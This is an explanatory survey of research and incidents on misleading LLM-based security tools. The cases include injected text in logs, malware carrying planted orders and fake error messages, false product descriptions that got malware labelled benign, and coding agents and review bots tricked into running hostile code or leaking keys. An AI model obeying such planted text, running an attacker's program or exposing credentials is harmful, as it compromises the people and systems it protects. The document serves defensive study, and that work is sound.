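The first setting had no defence. The second used a structured prompt that labelled each field and warned the model that the contents were untrusted. The third added a filter that removed suspicious phrases. The fourth used the structured prompt without the filter and limited the output to a few fixed labels or prewritten sentences. The table shows how often the two most successful kinds of text worked.

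| Task and kind of text | No defence | Structured prompt | Filtered input | Constrained output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification, false authority | 68% | 15% | 22% | 33% |
| Classification, imitated formatting | 17% | 17% | 22% | 16% |
| Summary, false authority | 49% | 44% | 35% | 24% |
| Summary, imitated formatting | 96% | 75% | 27% | 38% |
| Recommendation, false authority | 34% | 11% | 21% | 20% |
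| Recommendation, imitated formatting | 39% | 37% | 8% | 10% |

Text made to look encoded never worked as an attack. Direct orders never got a model to classify a malicious entry as benign, and they succeeded at most 15% of the time in the other tasks.

Across all 48 conditions, the average attack success rate fell from 26.6% without defences to 17.3% with structured prompts, 13.2% with filtering and 11.8% with constrained output. These averages understate the danger, because an attacker has no reason to use the kinds of text that fail. Text that claimed false authority or imitated formatting succeeded, on average, about half the time without defences and just under a quarter of the time with them.

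Constrained output did worse than a structured prompt alone against false authority in classification, at 33% compared with 15%. The margin of error is seven to nine percentage points, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Pandey and Bhujang suggest that the false claim has already influenced the model by the time the constraint applies, and that the limited choice of answers then leads to more "benign" decisions. They did not test this explanation, or a combination of filtering and constrained output.

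### Why summaries failed more often

A classifier outputs one label, but a model writing a summary selects which evidence to treat as important, what to leave out and how much doubt to express. Planted text can affect each of these choices.

The scoring also defined failure more broadly for summaries. A classification failed only if the model labelled a malicious entry benign, while a summary failed if it followed the planted text, left out the attack or ended by calling the entry harmless without justification. This broader definition can't explain the whole difference, because summaries of entries with the encoded-looking text had a failure rate of 0%, so GPT-4o mini was not leaving out attacks by default.

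With imitated formatting and no defence, 96% of summaries failed, but none counted as giving an explicit benign label. A monitor that looked only for such labels would have missed all of these failures, about 115 of the 120 summaries. In the web shop, the analyst might read that the server had handled routine traffic overnight and, with no verdict to question, would have no reason to open the log.

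A better check would compare the summary with the evidence. If the detection classifier flagged a request as a probable attack, ordinary code can test whether the summary mentions that alert. Pandey and Bhujang recommend requiring the model to cite the fields that support a verdict that a request is harmless. An analyst could then see when the only support came from a field the sender wrote.

The experiment tested only GPT-4o mini, with synthetic logs and no tools. GPT-4o mini is a weak choice for security work. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) found that advanced models were consistently better than weaker ones at telling genuine alerts from false ones when the alerts contained no planted text. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a more advanced model, classified 96 of 100 alerts correctly in one of the paper's tests.

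### Tests on newer models

In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, Canale (2026) tested Google's Gemini 4 and the smaller Gemini 3.1 flash-lite on logs from a simulated company with 200 employees. Each model read an alert and up to 25 of the events behind it, then decided whether to close the alert. The prompt told the models to treat every field as untrusted data.

Fixed texts that gave the models orders almost never worked. Flash-lite closed one case because of them and Gemini 4 closed none. Canale then had another model write the planted text, see the verdict and try again. This adaptive attacker got Gemini 4 to close 4 of 24 cases (17%) on the first attempt, and flash-lite to close 6 of 27 (22%). These figures exclude cases that the models had closed without planted text. With only 24 cases, Gemini 4's true rate could be anywhere from about 5% to 37%.

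The successful texts were cover stories that gave the suspicious activity an ordinary explanation, such as approved maintenance, and contained no instructions. The model treats such a story as data and accepts it as true, so strictly speaking it isn't a prompt injection, and training a model to ignore instructions in data does not address it. A human analyst might believe the same story, but either the analyst or the model could check it against the company's own maintenance records, which the attacker cannot write to.

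Gemini 4 also made many mistakes even when no attacker was trying to mislead it. In a related test, it removed about 90% of the false alarms but also closed 21 of the 59 alerts that showed a real attack. The earlier detection stage had found 39 attacks, and 12 of them were left with no open alerts.

Success rates have varied widely across recent tests. *Context Contamination in LLM Analysis of Network Security Logs* (Karanjai, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested three production models on 12,847 log entries, 2,569 of which contained planted text. The attacks aimed to hide activity, create false alarms, leak information or take over the output, and they succeeded 83.4% of the time on average. Splitting the planted text across several entries got it past filters that check one entry at a time, with a success rate of 76.4%. Filtering, stricter prompts and output checks together reduced the attack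 success rate by about 90%, to 8.4%.

In *LogJack*, Shah (2026) gave eight models tools for running commands and cloud logs with commands planted in them. The test harness intercepted the models' commands, so none took effect. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never issued a planted command word for word, while Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 8.8% of trials, GPT-4o in 52.5% and Llama 3.3 70B in 86.2%. When Shah told the models to report their findings without fixing anything, Llama's rate fell to 30% and no other model exceeded 2%. An assistant that only reads and reports is therefore a safer default, especially if it has no tools for making changes.

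Shah also found that realistic maintenance instructions worked on models that recognised more obvious attacks. Microsoft's commercial filter detected one of the 32 planted texts and Google's detected none, although both recognised the same texts when they appeared outside a log.

The range from 0% to 86% within a single test shows how much the choice of model matters. A buyer can't infer one product's risk from an average across several models, and a maker would have to repeat the tests whenever it changed the model or the prompt.

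### How much repeated attempts help

Suppose each of an attacker's requests has an 11.8% chance of success, the lowest average in the Watchtower experiment. If ten varied attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would be

1 − (1 − 0.118)¹⁰ ≈ 71.5%

Real attempts may not be independent, because the model, prompt and evidence are the same each time. In an extreme case, disguising might always work for 11.8% of attacks and never for the rest. Ten attempts to disguise the same attack would then have the same 11.8% chance of success as one.

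Canale's results show some of this dependence. Flash-lite closed 22% of cases after one attempt and 56% after eight, but independent attempts would have given about 86%. Gemini 4 closed 17% after one attempt and still 17% after four, compared with about 53% if the attempts had been independent. The rates were lower than independence would predict even though Canale's attacker saw the verdict after each attempt, which the sender of a web request usually can't.

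Repeating planted text within a batch of logs can make an attack less effective. *The blind sentinel*, from the Emerging Evaluations Project, describes 2,250 runs on five small open models, using planted text meant to get an attacker's email address into a security summary. The attack succeeded in 60.4% of runs when one of ten log entries contained the text, but in 13.6% when several did. The project suggests that the models may have treated the repeated text as noise.

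The number of other entries also mattered. A single planted entry among 50 never succeeded, even though the software retrieved it every time. Among 100, the software never retrieved it, so the model never read it. But large batches are a poor defence, because an analyst who investigates one suspicious address will narrow the search to a few entries.

Whether repeated attempts help also depends on the attacker's goal. An attacker who wants to get a false address into a report needs only one attempt to succeed. Hiding an intrusion is harder, because failed attempts leave evidence. In Canale's test, most attempts led the models to call the case malicious.

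An intrusion can also leave traces in several logs, some of which the attacker can't influence. Canale built a larger system that connected alerts about related people and machines, and sent the riskiest ones to analysts whatever the model concluded. The adaptive attacker targeted an alert in each of seven attacks on this system. Gemini 4 closed the targeted alert in two of them, but every attack still had another alert that the attacker couldn't influence. The web shop would lose this protection if its agent could close every alert about an address because of one log line.

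### The Gemini Cloud Assist flaw

Researchers at the security company Tenable found a flaw in how Gemini Cloud Assist explains log entries. This commercial Google assistant helps customers manage their systems on Google Cloud. Tenable's *The Trifecta* (2025) describes how the researchers sent a test service a request with text planted in the field that identifies the browser. When they then acted as a customer and asked the assistant to explain the resulting log entry, its summary included a link to a phishing page, which imitates a real page to steal passwords.

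The attacker needed only a publicly reachable service that logged requests, not an account with the victim. An ordinary question about recent errors could lead the assistant to read the poisoned entry, even if the customer never opened it. The interface hid the full entry unless the customer expanded a section called "Additional prompt details", so the default view showed the attacker's link without the text that had produced it.

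Tenable also described a more serious possibility. Because the assistant had permission to look up a customer's cloud resources, planted text might have led it to search for badly configured permissions and put the results in a link. Clicking the link would have sent those results to the attacker. Tenable said this "should be possible" but demonstrated only the phishing link.

Tenable's *Google Cloud Platform (GCP) Gemini Cloud Assist Prompt Injection Vulnerability* rates the flaw as medium risk. According to the advisory, Tenable reported it in December 2024, and Google said in March 2025 that it had fixed it. Google now shows links in all log summaries as unclickable text with the full address visible, and customers don't have to turn this on. The change makes phishing harder, but a poisoned log entry could still lead to a false statement in the summary.

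## Language models that analyse malware

A detection classifier scores a file but doesn't explain the score. VirusTotal and Microsoft now also offer language models that describe in plain words what a suspicious file appears to do. These models work from text, much of which the file's author wrote.

### How a program becomes text

A compiler turns a programmer's source code into machine instructions, which a language model can't easily read. A large program would also be too long for a model to take in at once. Analysis tools therefore extract the readable parts of a file and pass a selection to the model. The table shows the main kinds of evidence they collect.

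| Evidence | What it contains | How much of it the file's author controls |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | Maker's name, version, creation time | Nearly all |
| Strings | Readable text stored in the file, such as error messages and web addresses | All, including text that the program never uses |
| Imports | Operating-system functions that the program calls | Much, but the program needs some of them to work |
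| Decompiled code | An approximate reconstruction of the source code | Much, but the logic has to work |
| Digital signature | Cryptographic proof of who signed the file | Little, because the author can't forge another company's signature |
| Record of a test run | Files opened, connections made, data sent | Much, since the program chooses what to do and send |

A script needs no such conversion, so the model receives it as its author wrote it, including the comments, which are notes for human readers that the computer skips.

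*MARS* (Choi, 2026) tested how well six models detect malware from a program's metadata, strings and imports when nobody is trying to mislead them. About half of the 1,195 programs were malicious. On average, the models flagged 90.8% of the malicious Windows programs and 82.6% of the malicious Linux ones, but also about 5.7% of the harmless Windows programs. At that rate, a company that scans a million harmless files a day would get about 57,000 false alerts, so these models are better suited to checking files that another detector has already picked out.

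The detection rates also don't show that the models understood what the programs do. Choi trained a simple classifier on the processor type, the file size, the randomness of the bytes and whether the file was compressed or signed. On Windows programs its balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on malicious and harmless files, was 93.6%, compared with 92.4% for the language models. The classifier had the advantage of training on files from the same collection.

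### Text aimed at AI analysts in real malware

Malware authors have begun to include text meant to manipulate these models. Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) describes the first publicly documented case, a Windows program called Skynet that someone uploaded to VirusTotal in June 2025. The program contained text telling a model to disregard all earlier instructions and report that the file was clean. When the researchers gave the code to OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1, neither model followed the instruction, and both continued the analysis. The program looked half-finished, as it printed the data it collected on the screen instead of sending it to anyone.

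Cloudflare runs customers' scripts on its network and uses language models to check them for abuse. In March 2026, during routine work, its analysts found a more persistent attempt to influence AI reviewers. A script written to route internet traffic through Cloudflare contained thousands of lines in several languages assuring them that the code was harmless.

Cloudflare tested whether such notices help an attacker by adding them to 100 scripts it had already confirmed as malicious or abusive. Cloudflare's *Threat report* (2026) gives results for seven models over 18,400 calls. One cheaper model's detection rate fell from 90% to 67% when 20 comments were scattered through each script. The three most capable models detected as many scripts as before or slightly more. With 1,000 comments they detected even more, because the repetition looked suspicious.

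File size affected detection far more than planted comments did. Without planted comments, the models detected 94.1% of the scripts smaller than 100 kilobytes but only 17.6% of those larger than three megabytes. In the large scripts, a few malicious lines sat among thousands of lines of ordinary library code, and some scripts were too long for a model to read in full.

File size also complicates one of Cloudflare's main findings, that detection fell from 67% to 53% when the comments made up less than 1% of a file. Twenty comments are a smaller share of a large file than of a small one, so the under-1% group contains many of the large scripts that the models usually missed anyway. Among scripts of similar size, adding 20 comments lowered detection by at most about seven percentage points, and raised it in some size groups.

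Cloudflare recommends removing comments before analysis, which is a sensible default for scripts because comments don't affect what the code does. Compiled programs have no comments to remove, and their strings should stay because an analyst needs them. A tool should also report how much of a file the model read, so that nobody mistakes an unread part for a clean one.

### Refusals and missing verdicts

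A model that refuses to analyse a file can be as useful to an attacker as one that calls it clean. The Hades malware campaign of June 2026 spread through packages of ready-made code that programmers build into their own software. *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the security company Socket on one of the campaign's files, which opened with a long comment containing fake system instructions and text about nuclear and biological weapons. Socket believed the malware's author wanted to trigger a model's safety rules, or at least confuse the model, before it reached the malicious code.

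Zscaler's *Shai-Hulud Campaign Evolution* (2026) reports that this wave compromised 37 package files from 19 Python packages. According to SC Media, Socket counted 473 affected package files across all the related attacks. The planted text also contained an instruction for models to report the package as clean. A model might follow it and return a false verdict, or refuse to analyse the package and return no verdict. Software that treats "no finding" as "clean" would let the package through in either case.

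Tom's Hardware's *New malware campaign tricks AI scanners with fake nuclear weapon prompts* gives the only sign that the refusal worked. It reports that a user on X gave the file to Anthropic's Fable and the service paused the chat. That was one person using a general chatbot, and a company could set up a malware scanner differently. Socket also noted that pattern matching, code parsing and other conventional methods still detected the file.

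Models can also fail to return a verdict by accident. In Choi's test, none of the six models gave a usable answer for 11 malicious files. The extraction software limited the number of strings but not their length, and the evidence from these files ranged from 2.9 to 25.2 megabytes.

Zscaler advises that a scanner should escalate any file it refuses to analyse and never clear it. This is again a choice between failing open and failing closed, but a refusal arrives as a normal, well-formed reply, so the software around the model has to recognise it as a failure. Sending such files to a sandbox or an analyst by default would add little work if refusals are rare.

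### macOS.Gaslight

The most elaborate documented attempt to mislead a model that analyses malware is in a program that steals data from Apple computers. SentinelLABS's *macOS.Gaslight* (2026) links the program with high confidence to a cluster of activity aligned with North Korea. The program contains 38 fake system messages, about 3.5 kilobytes in all, which imitate the format an analysis tool might use to pass data to its model. The messages report expired credentials, a lack of memory, a full disk and repeated failures. SentinelLABS concludes that the author wanted the model's session to appear broken, so that the model would stop early or refuse to continue.

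A false error message differs from the order in Skynet because it could mislead a model that isn't obeying anybody. Stopping would be reasonable if the model's memory really had run out. The model needs a way to tell a real error from one quoted from the malware. The software that runs the session can provide this by keeping real error reports out of the text the model reads, so that any error there is a quoted one. If the disk is full, ordinary code can detect that and stop the analysis.

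SentinelLABS did not report testing whether the messages work. The static engines on VirusTotal had not detected the file by late June, a month after someone uploaded it, but this is weak evidence either way because conventional engines don't interpret English sentences.

The attempts are well documented, but none of these reports shows that planted text got malware past a deployed AI scanner. Successful attempts would be harder to find. Researchers learned of Skynet, Hades and Gaslight because somebody examined the files, and a file that a scanner wrongly cleared might never be examined.

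### ALIBI: a false account instead of an order

In controlled experiments, Choi and colleagues collected 50 malicious Windows programs and kept the 35 that Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly classified as malicious. They gave each program a small block of data that it never runs. The block coherently but falsely described the file as a legitimate product whose normal work would explain its suspicious features, all of which remained visible to the model.

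Gemini then called 30 of the 35 programs benign. When the researchers openly instructed the model instead, none of the 35 verdicts changed to benign.

GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 never called an altered program benign, but they often gave it a milder label than "malicious", usually "suspicious". GPT did so for 25 of the 35 programs and Claude for 15. The false account may not have caused all of these milder labels, because the researchers selected the programs using Gemini's original verdicts, not GPT's or Claude's. When the models still called a program malicious, their stated confidence, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell by an average of 0.074 for GPT and 0.019 for Claude. A milder label matters in a busy SOC because analysts open the files marked "malicious" first.

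The account also had to fit the file. A similar account led Gemini to call 16 of 40 malicious Linux programs benign, while GPT gave only one of the 40 a label milder than "malicious" and Claude gave three. Many of the programs resembled software for hijacking routers and other small devices. Gemini 2.5 Pro is older than the Gemini 4 that Canale tested on logs, so its results are a poor guide to Google's current models.

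Like Canale's cover stories in logs, ALIBI deceives the model by making part of the evidence false. The model still does what the operator asked, which is to make a judgement based on the evidence.

A short calculation shows how much such an account should count. By Bayes' rule,

odds of malware after reading the text = odds before × (chance that malware contains the text ÷ chance that harmless software does)

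Any malware author can easily copy a product description into a program. If malware is as likely as harmless software to contain one, the description should not change the verdict. Gemini, however, treated it as strong evidence that the program was harmless.

Warning the model that attackers control a file's strings and metadata helps only partly. Choi and colleagues wrote a defensive prompt that gave this warning and told the model to treat a file's statements about itself as unverified. In a new run without the prompt, Gemini called 29 of the 35 programs benign. With the prompt, it called 15 (42.9%) benign.

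The researchers propose that ordinary software should check the claims before the model reads them. If a file names a well-known company as its maker, the software can test whether that company signed it and pass on the result as "verified", "unverified" or "contradicted". The researchers did not build or test such a system. They left the code of the altered programs unchanged, but did not run the programs to confirm that they still worked.

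Even a genuine signature doesn't prove that a file is safe. In May 2026, according to Zscaler, attackers got inside a software project's build system and used it to publish 84 malicious package files. The files carried valid cryptographic records that correctly identified that system as their source. The model should therefore treat a verified signature as evidence of a file's origin, and still judge what the file does.

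### Filters that look for planted text

Makers could also try to remove planted text before the model reads it. Crawford and McClure (2026) tested this in *Investigating Detection and Obfuscation of Prompt Injection Attacks*, using an agent that analyses decompiled programs. They gave it 20 programs with planted text meant to make it describe a different program from the one it was examining.

A filter that searched for a fixed pattern missed all 20 programs after a small change in the text's format. Eight of the changed texts still misled the agent when it ran on Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and ten misled it when it ran on a larger model.

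The researchers then trained a neural network to recognise planted text. It flagged all 20 programs when given the list of strings from each file, but only 15 of the 24 functions that contained planted text when given the decompiled code. Decompiled code can include text that is missing from the list of strings, so a filter has to check everything the model will read.

The filter did much worse against an adaptive attack, in which the researchers looked for text that would both pass the filter and mislead the agent. They found such text for all 20 programs when the filter checked only the strings, and for 13 of the 20 when it checked the decompiled code. This shows that a filter with a perfect score on known attacks can fail against someone who studies it. The figures don't predict how often an attack would mislead a commercial product, because the programs were simple exercises and Qwen3-8B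 is far weaker than current commercial models. A filter trained on planted instructions is also unlikely to flag a product description.

### When one piece of text gains too much authority

A maker can instead let the text reach the model but restrict what that text can affect. *When Binaries Talk Back* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) starts from the point that a tool can extract text from a file correctly and the system can still use it wrongly. Four questions need separate answers: whether the extraction was accurate, who controls the content, whether the content may direct an action, and which claims it can support.

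One of the three kinds of error he describes is authority confusion, in which the system treats text from the file as if the analyst had written it. For example, a string in the file might recommend skipping a network check. The model can safely quote the string in its report, but if it skips the check, the file's author has made a decision that belongs to the analyst.

In evidence confusion, the system treats text as stronger proof than it is. For example, a program might contain a string that names a way of stealing passwords, which doesn't show that the program can steal them. A string extractor lists the string, a decompiler shows it again, and a third tool copies it into a summary. The model then has three records that seem to confirm one another, although all three come from the same place in the file. Antivirus verdicts had the same problem when vendors copied one another.

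Tainted state is an error that develops over time. A model writes down a guess based on the file's text, the system saves the note, and the guess is treated in a later session as an established finding, without any new evidence.

### Checking actions outside the model

Santos-Grueiro tested controls for authority confusion on 20 small programs that he had not used to develop the controls. He gave GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 a clean version of each program and a version with planted text, for 40 cases of each kind. Without controls, the models proposed the unsafe action called for by the planted text in 35 of the 40 cases that contained it. They did not propose it in any of the clean cases.

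The first control presented everything from the file as data, separate from the analyst's instructions. Unsafe proposals fell to 15 of 40, a large improvement but still more than a third.

The second control was ordinary code that worked independently of the model. To use a tool, the model had to submit a structured request, which the code checked against a list of permitted tools, the analyst's permissions and resource limits. The code denied all 15 unsafe requests and allowed all 40 requests for comparable actions that came from the analyst.

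Correct authorisation did not guarantee a good analysis. Only eight of the 40 cases with a legitimate request also met the standard for completing the task. Planted text can still influence which permitted tools the model chooses, and a model that spends its time on harmless but pointless checks may miss the malicious part of a file.

### Counting origins instead of records

For evidence confusion, Santos-Grueiro compared two rules for accepting a claim in a report. Both first discard records of the wrong kind. A string can prove that some text is present, for example, but a claim that the program can do something requires evidence from code that could actually run. If the claim needs *k* pieces of support, the rules are then

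basic rule: number of suitable records ≥ *k*

origin rule: number of separate origins among those records ≥ *k*

To apply the second rule, the system keeps a table that links each record to its source location in the file. The table is out of the model's reach, so the model can cite a record but can't change its listed origin. The comparison applied both rules to the same draft reports, so differences in the models' writing could not affect the result.

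| Claims accepted in Santos-Grueiro's tests | Basic rule | Origin rule |
|---|---|---|
| False claims with repeated evidence, 20 programs | 23 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
| Supported claims, same programs | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 |
| False claims with repeated evidence, three tools combined | 32 of 32 | 0 of 32 |
| Supported claims, three tools combined | 32 of 32 | 32 of 32 |
| False claims about clean versions, three tools combined | 6 of 32 | 6 of 32 |

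The tests with three tools used 16 further programs and the real output of Ghidra, r2pipe and angr, which analysts use to take programs apart. The basic rule accepted none of the false claims when the models saw the output of only one tool at a time, but accepted all of them when the outputs were combined in one report. Adding tools made false claims look better supported, although supported claims also passed more reliably with all three.

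In half of the combined cases, the records pointed to different places in the file, but the table showed that they all derived from one earlier source. The system had to trace the records back to that source before the origin rule could reject the claim. The errors in the last row of the table did not come from counting one source several times, so the origin rule could not correct them.

At first, the checks also did not cover the whole report. In all 32 combined cases with a false claim, the model repeated the claim in a free-text answer that neither rule examined. Santos-Grueiro solved this by having ordinary code write the final report from only the checked claims. This removes some of the model's fluent explanation, but a product could show that text separately, labelled as unchecked.

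The control for tainted state stores each note with its status, so that a guess stays marked as a guess until new evidence supports it. The system kept the correct status in all 16 trials. But no model tried to upgrade a stored guess without new evidence, so the trials don't show whether the control would have blocked such an upgrade.

### How far these results reach

All the programs were harmless, were written for the study, and ran on one type of Linux computer. This let Santos-Grueiro create matching clean versions and know for certain which claims were false, which would be hard with real malware. It also means the results don't show how often real malware would cause these errors.

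The figure of 35 in 40 describes one particular set-up, and the attack rate varied greatly between tests. In an earlier, broader experiment with 30 programs and four models, the models accepted the planted claim or instruction in only 38 of 480 cases without special protection. In a later test, where the models could use tools over two turns, planted text produced no unsafe proposals across 32 sessions.

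The origin rule can combine records only if the system has noted their connection. If an author puts similar text in two separate places, the table may list two origins, and the rule then depends on the requirement for evidence stronger than text. Each record must also keep its origin from the first tool to the final report. Many products pass findings between steps as plain paragraphs, so later checks can't reliably tell which findings came from the same place.

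## Security agents that can run code

A model that only analyses malware writes a bad report if it is misled, but an agent that can also run programs may act on the same mistake by running a command with the permissions of whoever started the agent.

Suppose a developer at the web shop wants to use a free library that converts customers' addresses into map coordinates, and asks an agent to check it for security problems first. The library comes as a repository, a folder of code and documentation that strangers wrote. The agent reads the files and chooses commands that might help, such as one that runs the library's tests. Software around the model passes each command to the computer's command line. The operating system runs the command because it comes from the developer's account.

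If the command starts a hostile program, that program can open whatever the developer can. On a developer's machine this usually includes credentials, meaning passwords and the keys that let software log in to other services. The program can usually send them out too, because the company's firewall lets developers' machines connect to the internet to download packages. The attacker can then log in to the shop's cloud account from anywhere, even if the developer closes the agent.

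The central step in the attack is remote code execution, in which an outsider gets a program to run on someone else's machine. After that, the attack no longer depends on the model. An agent that only read the code would avoid this step, but agents often run code to confirm that a suspected flaw is real.

### Friendly Fire

In July 2026, Boyan Milanov and Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, which studies the effects of AI on society, demonstrated such an attack on two popular coding agents. They called it Friendly Fire.

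| | Claude Code (Anthropic) | Codex (OpenAI) |
|---|---|---|
| Versions tested | 2.1.116, 2.1.196, 2.1.198 and 2.1.199 | 0.142.4 |
| Models | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
| Autonomous mode | Auto mode | Auto-review |

In both modes, an AI classifier can approve actions that would otherwise wait for a person. The researchers took a copy of geopy, a real library for looking up map coordinates, and added a hostile program and documentation that made running it look like a routine security check. They asked each agent to test the folder for security problems, and the agents ran the program without asking the user.

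The researchers designed the attack for Sonnet 4.6, but it worked on the other three models without changes. In some runs, Sonnet 5 detected that the planted files did not belong to the original library, and Opus 4.8 detected that they were inconsistent with one another, but both models still ran the program.

Friendly Fire gave the model a false account of what it was looking at, like the cover stories that misled Gemini in the tests on logs and malware. The documentation did not explicitly order the agents to do anything harmful. Claude Code had already caught a cruder attempt, in which the maintainer of a Java testing tool hid an instruction for coding agents to delete tests and code.

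The researchers report that they repeated the attack "numerous times, with success", but they give no success rate. They did not try to escape from a sandbox or do anything else after the program ran. The attack works only if the user has switched on an autonomous mode, but it needs no plug-ins or special configuration. Both companies have since released newer models, which the test did not cover.

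Even a low success rate could matter, because one poisoned library can reach many users. If *n* companies ask an agent to review it and each review has a probability *p* of running the program, the expected number of compromised companies is

*n* × *p*

An attack with a 1% success rate, tried once against each of 1,000 companies, would succeed against ten of them on average. Unlike the chance of at least one success, this average doesn't depend on whether the attempts are independent.

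### The dispute over using such agents for defence

Khlaaf and Milanov argue that changes to the models cannot remove the weakness. The AI Now Institute therefore advises organisations not to use AI agents in sensitive areas such as cyber defence, national security and critical infrastructure. Its detailed recommendation goes further and opposes letting any agent take in untrusted data if the agent can run arbitrary code, has access to a security-critical system, or produces output that informs security decisions. Read literally, this would rule out an agent that only searches logs and writes summaries.

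The institute also doubts the two usual remedies. It expects people who must approve every command to stop paying attention, and notes that sandboxes have their own flaws, including two that researchers disclosed in Claude Code's sandbox in 2026.

In Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn*, Eljan Mahammadli of the company Polygraf AI agrees that agents cannot reliably separate text from instructions and that a model update won't fix this, but he disputes the conclusion. He blames a particular design, in which a single process reads untrusted data, runs commands and has access to sensitive systems, with only a classifier to protect it. He would separate those powers and put stronger controls on the agent as it runs.

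The vendors present their autonomous modes as a compromise. The institute quotes Anthropic's explanation that with stricter settings "you can't kick off a large task and walk away". Both companies describe the modes as safer than letting the agent run everything unchecked. That comparison is fair for users who would otherwise remove all the checks, but a company that now approves each command by hand would lose protection by switching.

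The institute's case against sandboxes is weaker than its case against human approval. An attacker needs a second flaw to escape from a sandbox, usually an ordinary bug that the maker can patch, like the one in Symantec's unpacker. If the sandbox contains no keys and has no route to the internet, a hostile program inside it has little to steal and no direct way to send anything out. This protection is most useful when it is on by default, because many users will never set it up. It also has to stay on, but Codex's auto-review decides whether to approve commands that need more access than the sandbox allows, so a misled classifier can let a command past the sandbox even if the sandbox has no flaw.

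Avoiding these agents would also have a drawback, because they can find flaws before attackers do. In Project Glasswing, Anthropic promotes using its models to scan code and propose fixes, and OpenAI runs a similar programme called Daybreak. Endor Labs, a security company that has connected its product to Daybreak, says the programme aims to help defenders find, triage and fix vulnerabilities. The institute gives this benefit little weight because it considers the claims about AI's value to attackers unproven.

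That view has become harder to defend since July. The FBI warned on 13 November that criminals had been using ARTEX, an AI tool for breaking into systems, since at least August. Marc David (2026), in *ARTEX Honeypots*, cites the FBI's finding that some intruders went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours. Defenders who check their code only by hand may struggle to keep up.

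The evidence therefore supports Mahammadli's narrower conclusion better than a general ban. The web shop's developer could still use an agent to check the library, but on a temporary machine with no keys. The institute's caution is easier to justify for a power station, where one successful attack could do far more harm than a stolen key.

### Who is responsible for the flaw

According to the AI Now Institute, Friendly Fire fell outside the security disclosure policies of both Anthropic and OpenAI. These policies define which outside reports a company will treat as security flaws in its products. The researchers told both companies about the attack anyway and offered to help reproduce it.

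A company might exclude such findings because the user chose both the autonomous mode and the folder, and because researchers could keep finding new texts that mislead a model for as long as the company paid for them. But under secure by design, the maker takes responsibility for the customer's security. Both companies promote their agents for checking open-source code, and the attack used them for that purpose. If the makers don't count the result as a flaw, their customers bear a risk that they can't patch and may not know about.

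### Review bots in build pipelines

Some agents start automatically. Many companies include a bot that reviews each code change in their build pipeline, the automatic process that tests and packages software whenever someone changes the code. On GitHub, a site where developers store and share code, people propose changes by opening a pull request. On most public projects, any registered user can open one, so an attacker can send text straight to the bot.

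*How We Exploited CodeRabbit* (Amiet, 2025) describes how researchers at Kudelski Security used a pull request to run their own code on the production servers of CodeRabbit, an AI code review service. They obtained CodeRabbit's secret keys, along with read and write access to a million repositories, some of them private. Write access is more dangerous than read access because an attacker could have used it to add hostile code to software that other people install.

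The flaw was in how CodeRabbit ran Rubocop, a conventional program that checks Ruby code, and not in the language model. BeyondMachines' *CodeRabbit patches remote code execution flaw exposing repositories* explains that Rubocop used configuration files from the pull request, so an outsider could control how it behaved on CodeRabbit's own server.

CodeRabbit's model detected the attack but couldn't stop it, because the server ran Rubocop without waiting for the model's review. According to a passage of Kudelski's account quoted on the forum Hacker News, CodeRabbit posted a comment warning of a critical security risk while its server was running the researchers' code. Making the server wait would have helped in this case, but an attacker could still have misled the model into approving the change. Running Rubocop in a sandbox without CodeRabbit's keys would have protected the repositories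 regardless of the model's output.

CodeRabbit's *Our response to the January 2025 Kudelski Security vulnerability disclosure* credits Kudelski's researchers with helping the company fix the flaw "before it could be exploited maliciously". The researchers praised CodeRabbit's quick response, but said that other vendors they had contacted never replied and still had vulnerable products.

Kudelski Security also found a flaw in Qodo Merge, another review bot. A comment on a pull request could make the bot leak an access token (a kind of temporary password) that allowed changes to the repository. The attack worked with the default settings when the bot ran on GitHub Actions, GitHub's build service. A bot that only comments on code doesn't need permission to change it, so a secure default would have given it a token without that permission.

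In April 2026 the researcher Aonan Guan published an attack called Comment and Control, developed with help from Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University. SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* lists three affected products: GitHub's Copilot Agent, Google's Gemini CLI Action and Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review. Each read text that outsiders can write, such as a pull request title, and could use tools in response.

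In a post whose opening appears in ThreatCluster's *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (2026), Guan explains that the agents leaked the project's keys and access tokens through GitHub itself. In the attack on Anthropic's product, the agent posted its own key as a comment. A firewall that blocked connections to unknown servers would not have stopped this, because a review bot needs access to GitHub to work.

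One default setting limits the attack. *Three AI coding agents leaked secrets through a single prompt injection* notes that GitHub Actions normally withholds secrets when a pull request comes from a fork, a separate copy of the project that outsiders usually use to contribute. But a review bot needs a key to call its model, and if GitHub withholds that key, the bot can't review outsiders' changes. Those changes most need review, so a project has a strong reason to turn the protection off.

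According to VibecodedThis' *Researchers Hijacked Claude Code, Gemini CLI, and GitHub Copilot Using GitHub Comments*, all three vendors paid Guan a reward for the report, but none published an advisory or gave the flaw a CVE number, which security teams use to look up known flaws. The vendors accepted these reports, unlike Friendly Fire, but customers who relied on advisories or CVE numbers to decide what to update would still not have learned of the problem.

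Companies that make agents also run such bots on their own code. *Backdooring the next release of Codex through GitHub Action pipeline exploit chaining* (Worty and Madder, November 2026) showed how a prompt injection in the system that labelled bug reports for OpenAI's Codex could be the first step towards tampering with the Codex package that users install.

### Penetration-testing agents

With the owner's permission, penetration testers attack a system to find weaknesses before criminals do. An agent that does this work connects to servers it doesn't control, reads their replies and runs attack tools on its own machine. If a criminal has taken over one of those servers or set it up as a trap, its replies can contain an attack on the agent.

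Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, tested 14 attacks on CAI, an open framework for security agents, trying each one ten times. The attacks succeeded in 128 of the 140 attempts (91.4%), in about 20 seconds on average. The paper's 100% figure means that each of the 14 attacks worked at least once. The least successful attack, which hid instructions in comments and documentation, worked in seven of ten attempts.

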